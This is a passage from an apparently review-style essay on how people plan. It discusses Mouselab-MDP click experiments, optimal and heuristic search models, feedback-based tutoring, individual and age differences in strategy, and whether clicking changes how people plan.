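But these networks learn from choices alone. They describe how past outcomes affect the next choice, not which futures a person considers before making it. They also need a lot of data. Without pooling data across subjects, Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before the networks beat simpler models, whereas people in Mouselab-MDP studies usually complete 30 to 40. Training a large network on all subjects, then a small one for each subject to imitate it, reduced the number needed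 to 350 in a task with mice and made the networks usable for people with 150 to 200 trials each.

Networks can also help explain where strategies come from. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* describes networks with different combinations of human-like limits, trained on a task that people had also done. The network with all the limits, including a processing bottleneck and limited working memory, behaved most like people. As the limits varied, the networks' behaviour shifted between strategies that psychologists treat as distinct, which suggests that these strategies may lie on a continuum. If that also holds for planning, a list of 79 strategies divides a continuum, and many of the microscope's confusions between close variants are to be expected.

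Language models make it practical to use speech, the oldest kind of process data, on a larger scale. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026), 400 older adults described aloud how they would walk through a supermarket to buy ingredients for a dish. A language model converted each transcript into steps on a map. A statistical model then estimated one number for how reliably each person chose good moves and four for how much they talked and paused along the way. The statistical model recovered these numbers well in simulated data. But the first number is the β of the Boltzmann-rational model under another name, and calculating it requires assuming that everyone has the same goal. The method measures how well and how fluently people carry out a route, not how they search for one.

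The most direct evidence that process data change which model a program discovers comes from choices between gambles. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had language models propose a cognitive model for each participant, either from choices alone or from choices and what the person said while choosing. The models based on both predicted new data better. For 69.4% of participants, adding speech also changed the class of model, most often from models that compare the options directly to models that combine everything about an option into one overall value. However, choosing a gamble takes a single step and does not involve the order in which people consider future states, which matters most in planning.

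## Do people change their strategy when the task changes?

Payne and colleagues found that students searched a table of gambles differently when the probabilities changed. But people can also switch to a worse strategy, so to judge whether they adapt well, researchers need to know the best strategy for each task. That depends on how much effort each planning operation takes.

The team that developed Mouselab-MDP worked out the best strategies for several tasks and compared them with people's clicks in four experiments, published in 2022.

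### Is one more look-up worth its cost?

The team treated planning as a sequential decision problem of its own, called a metalevel MDP. Its states are belief states, and its actions are the planning operations plus one more action, which is to stop. Each planning operation leads to a new belief state with one more value uncovered. The reward for taking action a in belief state b is

$$r(b,a) = \begin{cases} \max_{p} V(b,p) & \text{if } a \text{ is stopping} \\ -\lambda & \text{if } a \text{ is a planning operation} \end{cases}$$

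Here λ is the cost of one planning operation (a look-up), and V(b,p) is the expected total of route p, counting each place that is still covered at its average value. Stopping earns the expected total of the best route found so far.

Take Ana's road trip, where each stop is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, +5 or +10. She has looked up the coast and found +5, so if she stops now, her best route is worth 5. If she looks up the harbour first, there are three possible results:

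| Harbour | Best route | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | Coast, harbour | 15 |
| +5 | Coast, harbour | 10 |
| −5 or −10 | Coast, cliffs | 5 |

The average is (15 + 10 + 5 + 5)/4 = 8.75, so looking up the harbour improves her trip by an average of 3.75 and is worthwhile if λ is below 3.75. Looking up the hills instead would change her plan only if they turned out to be worth +10, and the average improvement would be 1.25. If λ is 2, she should look up the harbour but not the hills, which matches best-first search.

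The harbour turns out to be worth +10, so her route now totals 15. No single click can reveal a better route, because even if the hills were worth +10, a route through them would have an expected total of only 10. The myopic model values each click as if it were the last, so it stops here whatever a click costs.

But two look-ups together could still help, because +10 at the hills and +10 at the lake or the spa would total 20. Suppose Ana looks up the hills and continues only if they are worth +10. Her chance of finding a better route is 1/4 × 7/16, or about 0.11, and the improvement would be 5, so she gains about 0.55 on average. She makes about 1.44 look-ups on average, so the plan is worthwhile if λ is below about 0.38, and the optimal model continues when λ is that low.

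The team calculated the optimal strategy by working backwards from the belief states where everything has been uncovered. The larger maps have billions of belief states, but for a given map and set of rewards, the strategy depends only on λ.

### Testing the models on new trials

The team compared the optimal model with the myopic model, random clicking and the 48 heuristic models described earlier, which combine three search orders with four shortcuts. Each heuristic model has a stopping rule of the form

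$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\theta + \beta_1 V_{\text{best}} + \beta_2\,(V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{next}})\right]\right)}$$

V_best and V_next are the expected totals of the best and second-best routes. The number β₁ sets the strength of satisficing, and β₂ sets how much the lead over the second-best route matters.

The heuristic models have three to nine adjustable numbers per person. The optimal model has λ and three numbers that describe random errors. The team used cross-validation so that the more flexible models wouldn't score better just by fitting noise. In the first experiment, they fitted each model to 20 of a person's 25 trials, used it to predict the clicks on the other five, and repeated this until they had predicted every trial once. They then summed the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. A difference of 1 between two models' totals means the clicks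 are about 2.7 times as likely under the higher-scoring model.

### When large rewards could be anywhere

The first experiment used the 16-reward map described earlier, where people can click only on the search frontier. Every place had the same four possible values as the stops on Ana's road trip. The final analysis included 95 people.

Participants planned well, earning an average of 4.94 points more per trial than random clicking and 0.92 points less than the most they could have earned with the same number of clicks. They clicked on a route with the highest expected total 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and 74.6% to 100% for the optimal model, depending on λ.

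The figure depends on λ because the planner's goal changes. When look-ups have a high cost, the planner should settle on a route quickly, and the current leader is the most likely choice. When the cost is low, the planner should search for an exceptional route, and a completely unexplored route may be more likely to turn out exceptional than one already known to be fairly good. The optimal model therefore predicts that people who click more will follow best-first search less closely, and they did (a correlation of −0.48). Part of this correlation is automatic, because all routes are tied on the first click and any choice counts as best-first. Correcting for this weakened the correlation to −0.35.

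People's decisions to stop matched the optimal model less well. Both stopped more readily when the best route was good and when it was far ahead of the next best. But the lead mattered about 4.7 times as much as the route's own value in the model, and only about twice as much for people. As a result, people were too willing to stop at a good route when another was almost as good.

The optimal model predicted the clicks better than any best-first model, by more than 1,250 in total, or about 13 per person. However, it was the best model for only 45 people, while a best-first model was best for 41 and some other model for 9. This count favored the best-first family, which had 16 versions and was counted as best if any one of them was. Even so, the counts are close, and the optimal model's overall lead may come largely from a minority of people whom the best-first models predicted badly.

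Best-first search earns nearly as much as the optimal strategy on this map, so the tie makes little difference to whether people planned well. But because of the tie, we can't tell from this experiment whether people weigh the costs and benefits of each look-up or just follow a simple rule that happens to work on this map.

In an earlier study by Callaway and colleagues, 51 people used the 12-place web and paid $1 per click. The optimal model again fitted the clicks best, but it improved on the log-likelihood of random clicking by only 11.5%, compared with 8.3% for best-first search.

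### When the large rewards move

The second experiment tested whether people keep using best-first search when it stops working. The 298 participants only had to choose one of four roads, each with five places, and they again had to uncover places from the start outwards. The team varied where the large rewards could be. In the "increasing" version, for example, the last place on each road was worth +20 with a probability of 2/3 and −40 otherwise, while every other place was worth +1 or −1. Someone who follows one road to its end and finds +20 has little reason to check another, so depth-first search works well.

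| Version | Where large values can be | Classical search that works best | Best model of people's clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | First place on each road | Breadth-first | Optimal, by 1,276 |
| Constant | Anywhere | Best-first | Best-first, by 2,150 over the optimal model |
| Increasing | Last place on each road | Depth-first | Optimal, by 606 |

In each version, whichever of the three classical search orders worked best also best predicted people's clicks. (For this comparison, the team left out depth limits, which let the other two orders imitate breadth-first search.) No single search order could explain the behaviour in all three versions.

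The "constant" version is an exception. In that version, best-first search that stops once the lead is large enough beat the optimal model, and by a wider margin than the optimal model won by in either of the other versions. Together with the near tie in the first experiment, this suggests that the optimal model is most useful for explaining how people respond to an obvious pattern in the rewards. Without such a pattern, a simple rule describes people's behavior at least as well.

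People can respond even more strongly when they are free to click anywhere. In another experiment by Callaway and colleagues, 53 people planned in the web of cash. When the far ends varied most, 95.0% of first clicks were on a far end, compared with 0.3% when the first steps varied most. People also adjusted when they stopped clicking. When the far ends varied most, they stopped 81.6% of the time when they found a far end with the highest possible value.

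Jain and colleagues used the computational microscope to identify the strategies people used, after practice, in four versions of the web. Scores again run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Version | Most common strategy | Share of trials | Score | Trials without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, far ends vary most | Search far ends for the best possible value | 45.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| Five steps, far ends vary most | Search far ends for the best possible value | 20.8% | 1.00 | 16.2% |
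| Three steps, first steps vary most | First steps and far ends, until a gain | 32.7% | 0.97 | 12.5% |
| Three steps, same range everywhere | First steps, until one is good enough | 17.9% | 0.81 | Under 3% |

People almost never searched for the best endpoint when the values of the first steps varied most or when the range of values was the same at every step. When the range was the same, the most common strategy was not particularly well adapted, and people used the best-scoring of the common strategies on only 5.5% of trials. These results fit those of the second experiment, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because Jain and colleagues took two of their four datasets from the earlier work by Callaway and colleagues.

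The 45.1% figure probably overstates how often people find the best strategy by themselves. Some participants in that experiment had received feedback designed to teach that strategy, and those without feedback used it on 31% of trials.

The last column also doesn't fit the idea that people plan more when planning pays more. When the range is the same everywhere, the best strategy earns about $9 per trial, and almost everyone planned. When the far ends vary most, planning can earn about $40, yet people didn't plan at all on about a tenth of trials. Different people took part in each version, so the difference may come from recruitment or boredom. Still, average results can match the optimal model even when one group does not adapt at all.

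### A preference for searching forwards

In the third experiment, the team returned to the 16-reward map but let people click anywhere. They tested 291 people in three versions. In the "increasing" version, the first steps were worth up to 2 points and the far ends up to 18. The "decreasing" version reversed this. In the "constant" version, every place again had the same range of rewards.

In the increasing version, people most often clicked on a far end first, as the optimal model predicted. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which people can only simulate the future in the order it would happen.

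In the constant version, people strongly preferred to start by uncovering a first step, although starting with a second step is equally good under the optimal model. Each first step on this map leads to only one second step, so every route that includes one also includes the other, and uncovering either is equally informative. Overall, 92.4% of people's clicks were on a place next to the start or directly after one they had already uncovered, compared with 75.5% of the optimal model's clicks.

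This forward-search bias barely reduced people's earnings, because a strategy restricted to forward search earns almost as much on this map. Adding the bias to the models as one extra number per person improved their predictions considerably. The optimal model predicted the clicks best in all three versions, both with and without the bias. However, the competing models had no pruning or depth limits, because it is unclear how to define these when people can click anywhere. When the team gave the heuristic models a stopping rule that took the full range of possible rewards into account, the optimal model no longer predicted the clicks best in the constant version.

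In the fourth experiment, which looked less like a game, 93 people acted as travel agents and planned a route from one city to a particular destination on an island with 11 cities. Several roads could lead to the same city. A hotel in each city cost $25, $35, $50 or $100, and people had to type the city's name to see the price. The optimal model with a forward-search bias predicted these look-ups best, by 295. Without the bias, it did worse than breadth-first search, which searches forwards by default.

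People broke the forward order on only 7.2% of look-ups, and were more likely to break it when doing so was more valuable. Since they typed the names, the bias towards forward order can't come only from a reluctance to move the mouse far. They may still have been reading the map outwards from the starting city, the way people read a page from the top.

The team suggests two reasons why forward search might be the default. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know which situations they could reach until they have thought through the steps that lead there. It is also usually easier to imagine what an action would lead to than to work out which action could have led to a given result. People may therefore be keeping a habit that works well in everyday life, even in a task where they can see the whole map.

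Experiments without clicking also provide evidence that people can reverse direction. *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (Sharp and Eldar, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,299 people. Sharp and Eldar predicted that people would work backwards when there are more possible future events than present ones, and forwards when there are fewer. *Why people predict backward or forward* gives the example of a maze on paper with many dead ends and only one route to the exit, where tracing back from the exit avoids the dead ends.

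In the experiments, people learned which emojis tended to follow which, and then chose starting emojis that would lead to a rewarded one. The researchers could use these choices to infer whether people thought forwards from the start or backwards from the goal, because some starting emojis appeared more often than others during learning, which affects only backward prediction. Suppose a trident leads to the goal 60% of the time and an anchor 40%, but people see the anchor four times as often. In 100 trials, they would see the trident lead to the goal 12 times and the anchor 32 times. Someone who thinks forwards from each emoji will choose the trident, while someone who remembers what usually came before the goal will choose the anchor.

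People's choices showed backward prediction when there were more possible futures and forward prediction when there were fewer, including in tasks with two actions. This supports the conclusion that people search forward by default but can change strategy. But these choices depend on associations that people learned over many trials, so they don't show the order in which someone considers future states while planning a new route.

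### Do people plan near-optimally?

The four experiments support a limited version of this claim, that in small tasks with clear rules, people look where the valuable information is and usually stop searching at a sensible point. The optimal model predicted their clicks better than the original heuristic models in seven of the eight versions tested. But what counts as optimal depends partly on how researchers set the cost of planning.

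In these experiments, the team estimated each person's planning cost, λ, from that person's own clicks. Someone who makes two clicks where others make ten is therefore assigned a high planning cost, so it is hard to show that anyone plans too little. The earlier experiment is a stricter test because it used a fixed $1 fee. Callaway and colleagues found that 45.0% of people's planning operations in that experiment were suboptimal. People stopped too early in 28.3% of these errors, stopped too late in only 6.3%, and clicked on the wrong place in the rest. On average, they scored about 70% of what the best strategy earned. Even this doesn't prove that they planned too little, because anyone who finds clicking tedious has a reason beyond the $1 fee to click less.

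People also had a lot of help. The instructions described the possible rewards and showed examples. In the second and third experiments, people had to pass a quiz on where the largest rewards could be. After that, they planned 25 routes and saw the result of each one immediately. These experiments show that people can use information about where to look, but they provide much less evidence about whether people would discover it for themselves, or how long that would take.

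The tasks also placed almost no demands on memory, since uncovered values stayed on the screen. In *Revealing human planning strategies with eye-tracking*, Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) showed each value only while a person looked at it and allowed 15 seconds per trial. People earned 75% of the possible reward, barely more than the 73% they would have earned by always taking the best next step. Kuperwajs and colleagues list the best way to search with limited memory as an open question. A fixed cost per operation, as in the metalevel MDP, doesn't capture the risk of forgetting the first route while considering the third.

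The result of every move in these tasks was also certain, so it was best to finish planning before acting. In a follow-up experiment that allowed people to plan between moves, they did so on only 3.9% of trials. If a road might be closed, planning several days ahead could waste effort, and the best strategy might be to drive to the first town and then plan again. The four experiments can't show whether people adapt to that kind of uncertainty.

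These results also don't explain how people find good strategies. Participants presumably don't work through billions of belief states in their heads. They might estimate the value of one click at a time, but the myopic model, which does this, generally predicted their behaviour poorly. They might instead learn from experience which clicks are useful, though the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how people could learn this so quickly.

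People's choices in other tasks also suggest that they adapt how far ahead they plan. Eluchans and colleagues found this for people collecting gems on a grid. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* reports that both younger and older adults planned further ahead in three-step problems than in two-step ones. In the three-step problems, most people planned at least two steps ahead on average, but in the two-step problems they averaged less than two. They may have made less effort when the problem was easier. However, nobody can plan more than two steps ahead in a two-step problem, so any lapse pulls the average below two, and that limit could explain some of the difference.

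The pruning experiment by Huys and colleagues suggests that people don't always adapt, since they stopped considering a path at a large loss about as often when this cost them money as when it didn't. The Mouselab-MDP results don't contradict this, because although people in the increasing version of the second experiment did search past losses on the way to the end of a road, those losses were only one point each. A version with large early losses followed by larger gains would test whether people can learn to keep searching past large losses.

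The best evidence of adaptation outside the laboratory comes from chess. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games that used a chess program to estimate how much a player could gain in each position by thinking further ahead. Players spent more time on positions where thinking was more valuable, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. Nobody told these players where the rewards were, and they had far too many possible moves to consider them all. But thinking time measures only how long they planned, not which moves they considered or in what order.

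## How much do strategies differ between people and change with practice?

The differences between tasks described so far are mostly differences between averages. Within a single task, people differ from each other, and many also change strategy from one trial to the next. Jain and colleagues used the computational microscope to count the types of strategy that people used in the web of cash whose far ends vary most:

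| Type of strategy | Share of all trials | People who ever used it | How often those people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting with limited backward planning | 50.4% | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| Frugal planning (few or no clicks) | 14.8% | 34.1% | 41.2% |
| Miscellaneous | 11.3% | 43.8% | 24.6% |
| Local search (staying near places already uncovered) | 7.4% | 27.3% | 25.8% |
| Myopic planning | 6.5% | 29.0% | 21.2% |
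| Frugal goal-setting (a few far ends and little else) | 6.1% | 29.0% | 20.0% |

The most common type includes Ana's strategy, and the figures again seem to include people who received feedback designed to teach it.

### Variety between people and within one person

People skipped planning, making no clicks at all, on 13.2% of trials. About 26.1% of people did this at least once, and they did it on 47.8% of their trials on average. Short-sighted planning was more temporary, since people who ever used a myopic strategy did so on only about a fifth of their trials.

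The percentages of people who used each type in the table add up to 232%, so the average person used at least 2.3 of the six types. Some of this variety is probably labelling error, because a person is counted as having used a type even if the only evidence is one mislabelled trial.

In their 2019 study of 176 people, Jain and colleagues found that 66 (37.5%) kept the same strategy throughout. More than half of these 66 never planned at all. On four questions that tested attention, they also made more mistakes than people who had learned something (1.7 against 0.8), so some of them were probably just clicking through the experiment. The other 110 people changed strategy about 11 times each in 31 trials, judging by the total number of changes. The average over all 176 people, about seven changes, is therefore not typical of either group.

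Average scores can mislead in the same way. In a tutoring experiment by Callaway and colleagues, people who practised without help scored 77 on average, on a scale where 0 is choosing a route at random and 100 is planning as well as possible. But the scores clustered at a high level and a low one. Callaway and colleagues estimated that a person who always starts with a far end scores 67 points more than one who never does. By that estimate, the first would score about 100 and the second about 33, so few people would score close to 77.

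Averaging across people can also hide how each person learns. Suppose 30 people each switch abruptly from no planning to goal-setting, with one person switching on each trial. The group's use of goal-setting then rises in a straight line, as if each person were learning gradually.

### How strategies change with practice

In the 2019 study, near-optimal goal-setting rose from about 4% of the first five trials to 30% of the last five. Trials without planning fell from 34% to 25%, and the short-sighted strategy of stopping at a good enough first step fell from 11% to 5%.

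Only 49 of the 176 people learned the near-optimal strategy, and they reached it in 38 different ways. Jain and colleagues found that in 35% of cases, just before learning it, these people were uncovering all the far ends, even after finding a +48. In 27%, they were searching the far ends properly but also checking the routes to bad ones, and in 21% they were uncovering both first steps and far ends. So most of them already knew where to look but still had to learn how much they could skip.

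Feedback can speed this up, depending on what the feedback is about. Jain and colleagues applied the microscope to an experiment in which 164 people planned 30 routes each. During the first ten, one group received feedback on how they planned. After every click, a program told them which click would have been best and made them wait if theirs was worse. Another group received feedback only on their moves, and had to wait longer the worse a wrong move was. The third group received no feedback.

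| | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the near-optimal strategy | 58% | 24% | 31% |
| Trials with forward planning | 2% | 15% | about 15% |

Feedback on moves is a poor guide to planning, because how good a move turns out to be depends partly on luck. In the similar experiment by Callaway and colleagues, the program compared each first move with the best one for someone who could see the whole web. Suppose two far ends each hide a +48. Ana finds one of them, stops looking, and takes a route worth $42. The route to the other is worth $60, so she gets a message that she went the wrong way and has to wait, although another click wouldn't have been worth its fee. Ben looks only at the first steps, happens to set off in the best direction, and gets no penalty.

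The evidence that feedback on moves makes planning worse is weaker. The drop from 31% to 24% is highly significant in the analysis by Jain and colleagues, but the reported test statistics are only that large if every trial counts as a separate observation. With about 55 people per group, four people who never found the strategy could account for the whole difference. In an experiment with 151 participants, Callaway and colleagues compared people rather than trials and found no significant difference between feedback on moves and no feedback.

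### Does everyone learn in their own way?

Jain and colleagues found that 86% of people went through a sequence of strategies that nobody else shared. This is weaker evidence of individuality than it seems, because with 79 strategies and 30 trials, almost any two sequences will differ somewhere. The microscope also mislabelled about one in five trials in simulations, so it could easily assign different sequences to two people who learned in exactly the same way.

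Grouping the strategies into types reveals some common paths. Without feedback, 7% of people stuck to frugal planning, 6% used goal-setting from the start, and another 6% went from myopic planning through local search to goal-setting. With feedback on planning, 22% used goal-setting from the start and 16% switched to it from a miscellaneous strategy. The five most common paths in this group, followed by 57% of people, all ended in goal-setting.

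Among people who got feedback on their moves, the most common path was to keep using frugal planning (11%), and another 4% went back and forth between frugal and myopic planning. The 2019 study found that this kind of feedback made people change strategy more. Both results can be true if feedback that a move was wrong makes people try something else without showing them what to try.

### Discovering a strategy nobody taught

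Many people have probably planned backwards from a goal before, so those who start doing so in the web of cash may be choosing a strategy they already know rather than discovering a new one. He and Lieder therefore used the web with unequal fees described earlier, whose best strategy would be unfamiliar. It includes paying 30 points to see which of two ends is worth +50 and which −50. The fee is worth paying, though it looks high, because it guarantees 50 − 30 = 20 points, while guessing between the ends gives 0 on average.

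He and Lieder counted a person as using the adaptive strategy on a trial if they uncovered first steps until they knew which one direction starts with a gain, by seeing it or by elimination, and then uncovered exactly one of that direction's ends. A person could meet this definition without understanding the strategy or using it again. The share who met it rose from 0.79% on the first trial to 28.57% on the last of 120. The low initial share suggests that people rarely make the right clicks by chance. He and Lieder analysed 349 people, but the percentages match 3 and 108 of the 378 who finished, including some who never clicked.

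He and Lieder tested several explanations of how people learn. In the one they favour, metacognitive reinforcement learning, people learn which planning operations to perform in the same way as they learn which actions to take, by repeating what paid off. A strategy is a list of weights w on 63 features of the possible clicks, much like those in the click model. After each trial, the weights change:

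$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t\,\nabla_w \ln P(c_t \mid b_t, w)$$

Here c_t is the t-th planning operation and b_t the belief state before it. R_t is the reward that followed, minus fees. The gradient ∇ is the change in weights that would make the operation more likely, α is the speed of learning, and γ gives later operations less influence. (The formula in the paper credits each click only with its own immediate reward, which would be its fee. The standard algorithm credits it with everything that follows, as here.)

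Suppose Ben has found the right direction and is equally likely to guess or to pay to look at one of its ends. His preference for looking depends on a single weight, which starts at zero. He looks and gains 20 points after the fee. The gradient for a choice between two equally likely options is 0.5, so with α = 0.05 the weight rises by 0.05 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.5, and his probability of looking next time rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If he had guessed and been lucky, he would have gained 50 points, and his probability of looking would have fallen to 0.22. A lucky guess therefore changes the probability more than a successful look does, and in the wrong direction, which may help to explain why so few people discovered the strategy.

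Models that include learning described 90% of participants better than a model without it. Of these, metacognitive reinforcement learning was best for 61% of people, and a model of mental habit, in which people tend to repeat earlier clicks whatever the result, was best for 39%. A model that learns to choose between the microscope's 79 strategies was best for fewer than 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this last model, because the 79 strategies don't include the best one for this web, only a similar one that always uncovers all three first steps.

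The habit model's success is partly misleading. It fitted 121 people best, but 21 of them had uncovered the whole web early on, worked out how it was built, and then switched to the best strategy. They then repeated themselves because they had nothing left to learn. None of the models can represent this kind of sudden insight. When He and Lieder simulated learning with parameter values fitted to people's clicks, every model reached the best strategy more slowly than people did.

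*Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (He and Lieder, 2025) made three additions to the reinforcement-learning model to try to close this gap. The first was a "pseudo-reward" for useful information, equal to how much better the person's new plan is than the old one, given what they now know. If Ben was going to guess the end that turns out to be −50, and looking lets him switch to the +50, the pseudo-reward is 100. If looking confirms his plan, it is 0. The second addition let people differ in how unpleasant they find the effort of planning. The third assumed that people work out what they would earn if they stopped planning now, rather than learning the value of stopping from experience.

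Models with at least one of these additions fitted about 70% of people better than the plain model did. The pseudo-reward improved the fit for about 30% of people, personal effort for 35%, and working out the value of stopping for 9%. People in the last group made 0.43 clicks per trial, compared with 1.70 for everyone else, and scored about 5 points less. People described by either of the other two additions scored less than 2 points higher than those who weren't, which is a small difference because scores had a standard deviation of about 34. None of the new models learned as fast as people either. Each model also has 63 starting weights to fit to one person's clicks, so which model best describes an individual is less certain than the differences between groups.

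People also struggled to discover an unfamiliar strategy in a different task, where they moved through a network of rewards and did best by accepting an early loss. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes only one player in the human-only groups who discovered this strategy alone. Coders judged that seven of the 120 first-generation players mentioned it in their written descriptions, but most of these descriptions were vague.

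### Can people learn a better strategy and keep it?

Callaway and colleagues built a program to teach people the best strategy, using the metalevel MDP to calculate how much worse each click was than the best option. A person who made a poor click had to wait at least two seconds, and longer for worse mistakes, while the program highlighted the right places to click. A person who moved without planning had to wait 42 seconds. After ten practice trials, the feedback stopped and everyone took the same test.

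The table shows average test scores from five experiments, again on a scale from 0 for a random route to 100 for the best strategy or a close approximation to it:

| Test | Practice with feedback on planning | Practice with feedback on moves | Practice without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step web, same day | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step web, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
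| Equal ranges, in practice and test | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

On the same web, people who had received feedback on their planning clicked a far end first on 97.7% of test trials, compared with 66.1% for those who had practised without feedback. This difference accounted for all of the improvement in their scores. Each click cost three times as much on the five-step web, but the same strategy still worked well there.

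The advantage also lasted overnight. About 83.5% of people returned for the second day, and similar numbers dropped out of each group, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the result. But one day is short, and a difference between group averages doesn't show that the people who planned best on the first day still planned best on the second.

The road trip was a harder test of transfer. It resembled the earlier travel-agent task with hotel prices, but people could end at any city with an airport, and every second cost money. Hotel prices varied much more in airport cities, so it was better to check those first, but nobody told the participants this. People trained with feedback on planning did so on 46.3% of trials, compared with 39.4% both for people who practiced without feedback and for people who got feedback on their moves, and 23.5% for people who only watched a video about making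 plans. Almost everyone trained with feedback on planning had learned to start with the far ends of the web, yet they did not apply this lesson to the road trip more than half the time. They scored significantly higher than people who practiced without feedback, but not significantly higher than people who got feedback on their moves. Transfer may be even smaller in everyday life, since the participants had just answered questions about how to apply what they had learned to a road trip.

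In another experiment, some people received only the waiting times, some only the advice, and some both. Only the group that received both did significantly better than people without feedback. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the waiting times are especially important, but since they didn't help significantly on their own, I think the safer reading is that people need both.

In a further follow-up, people kept using the taught strategy in a web where it was no longer especially effective. This is good evidence that they had learned a particular way of searching rather than a general skill of working out where to look. It also means that a person's clicks can reflect ten minutes of earlier training as much as the current task.

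### Age and mental health

If strategies depend so much on experience, differences between groups of people may come from what they have learned rather than what they are able to do. Das (2023), in *Adaptive Learning in Later Life*, tested this idea by comparing age groups. In the first of two experiments, 49 people aged 19 to 24 and 29 people aged 48 to 70 planned 30 routes in the web of cash. When Das compared their clicks with six strategies, both groups used the best strategy most often, but the older group used depth-first search almost as often. In the last five trials, younger people used the best strategy 69.0% of the time and earned $37.4 per trial, compared with 58.6% and $24.7 for older people.

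In the second experiment, some people practised with the tutoring program for 15 trials and then planned another 15 routes without it:

| Earnings per trial in the last 15 trials | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| With tutoring | $39.0 | $36.8 |
| Without tutoring | $24.9 | $19.3 |

The program clearly helped both age groups, and the older people who used it earned more than the younger people who didn't. Das also concludes that it helped close the gap between the groups, but the evidence for this is weak. There was no significant age difference without tutoring either, though with only 14 older and 17 younger people in that condition, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The untutored younger people also earned about $12 less than the younger people did on the same task at the end of the first experiment, a difference about as large as the age gap in that experiment. The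 median age of the older groups was only 52 or 53, so these results are little evidence about old age.

Studies that infer planning from choices give similar results. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* found that 27 people over 60 planned fewer steps ahead than 25 people under 40. Working memory and processing speed explained only part of the difference. Older people also seemed to use various simple shortcuts, which fits the idea that they differ in strategy as well as capacity. Neither study followed people as they aged, so the gap could also reflect differences between generations, such as experience with computer games.

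Researchers know much less about how strategies differ between people with and without psychiatric conditions. The most consistent finding is that compulsive behaviour is associated with weaker model-based planning (using a mental map of where actions lead). *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning* reports that this association is small and appears both in patients and in the general population. For anxiety, *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025) notes that clinicians have suggested a change in planning but have not shown what it is.

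*Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* reports that patients with more severe symptoms relied more on a simple strategy (a correlation of 0.36) and less on a demanding one (−0.22). However, the task involved learning from feedback rather than planning ahead, and the choice data don't show what the patients considered first or when they stopped. Felso used Mouselab-MDP, which lets researchers observe both, and found that neither cost weights nor strategy labels predicted psychiatric symptoms in a general sample.

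### Does a strategy belong to the person?

Nobody knows whether a planning strategy is a lasting trait, and the same is true of Felso's cost weights. Researchers do not appear to have tested anyone on Mouselab-MDP twice, weeks apart.

Repeating the test would not settle this, because people learn from the first session. If Ana discovers goal-setting in March and uses it again in April, she may have a lasting tendency to look far ahead, or she may just remember what worked. The overnight experiment shows that such memories can last for at least a day. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the rewards between sessions, so that a remembered strategy no longer works, and checking whether people who found a good strategy quickly the first time do so again.

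A registered study at UCLA will repeat a set of decision tasks over a year and use statistical models to separate lasting differences between people from temporary states. It will then compare the lasting differences with psychiatric symptoms. A similar design would work for Mouselab-MDP, which the study does not use.

There is some evidence that a person's way of working carries over from one task to another. Kasumba, Barbour and Ho (2026), in *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces*, used records from 11,080 players of PowerWash Simulator, a video game about cleaning. They wanted to predict how a player would move around one level, a fire station, from what the same player had done in two earlier levels. They divided the fire station into six zones and gave each player a score:

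$$S = z(\text{switches}) + z(\text{returns}) - z(\text{run length}) + z(\text{jump distance})$$

Each z compares the player with the average. A high score means the player often switches between zones, returns to earlier ones, stays briefly in each and makes long jumps. Kasumba and colleagues called the highest-scoring 35% "Zone Hoppers" and the lowest-scoring 35% "Zone Planners", and left the rest out of the main test.

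Summaries of how much a player achieved in the earlier levels predicted the style barely better than chance. Records of where the player went, and in what order, predicted it better, and records from both levels together predicted it better than records from either one. This supports using process data. But leaving out the middle 30% makes the prediction easier, and all three levels belong to the same game. The records also show the order in which people cleaned but not what they considered beforehand, so a player who moves back and forth between zones may have planned the whole route or none of it.

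## Do clicks show how people plan when nothing forces them to click?

In the Mouselab-MDP experiments, people could see a reward only by clicking on it, and they usually gave up some money or time to do so. People don't have to click when they plan a drive with a paper map, or when they plan in their heads in the shower. Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by measuring it "reactivity". If clicking changes how people plan, the strategies inferred from clicks may not be the ones people use elsewhere.

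The fee for clicking is one reason to expect reactivity. When the far ends of the web of cash vary most, Ana's strategy of stopping at the first +48 beats uncovering everything only because each click costs $1. If clicks were free, a sensible person would search thoroughly.

People may also follow search orders in Mouselab-MDP that they couldn't manage in their heads, because uncovered values stay on the screen. Best-first search, for example, requires a planner to keep track of the total of every route considered so far, which is easy with those values in view and much harder without them.

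Mouselab-MDP's developers reply that each click stands in for an act of recall or imagination, and its fee for the effort that act requires, so the problem of what to consider next stays the same. This is a reasonable defence of studying how people solve that problem, but it doesn't show that they solve it the same way when looking is nearly free or when they have to remember what they found.

### What the mouse changes in one-off choices

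In 1996, Gerald Lohse and Mouselab co-designer Eric Johnson tested whether the original version changed the behavior it recorded. They had people choose between apartments and between gambles, and recorded their search with either Mouselab or an eye tracker. The two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures, including which options people chose. People took longer to acquire information with Mouselab, and Lohse and Johnson concluded that this made people search more systematically.

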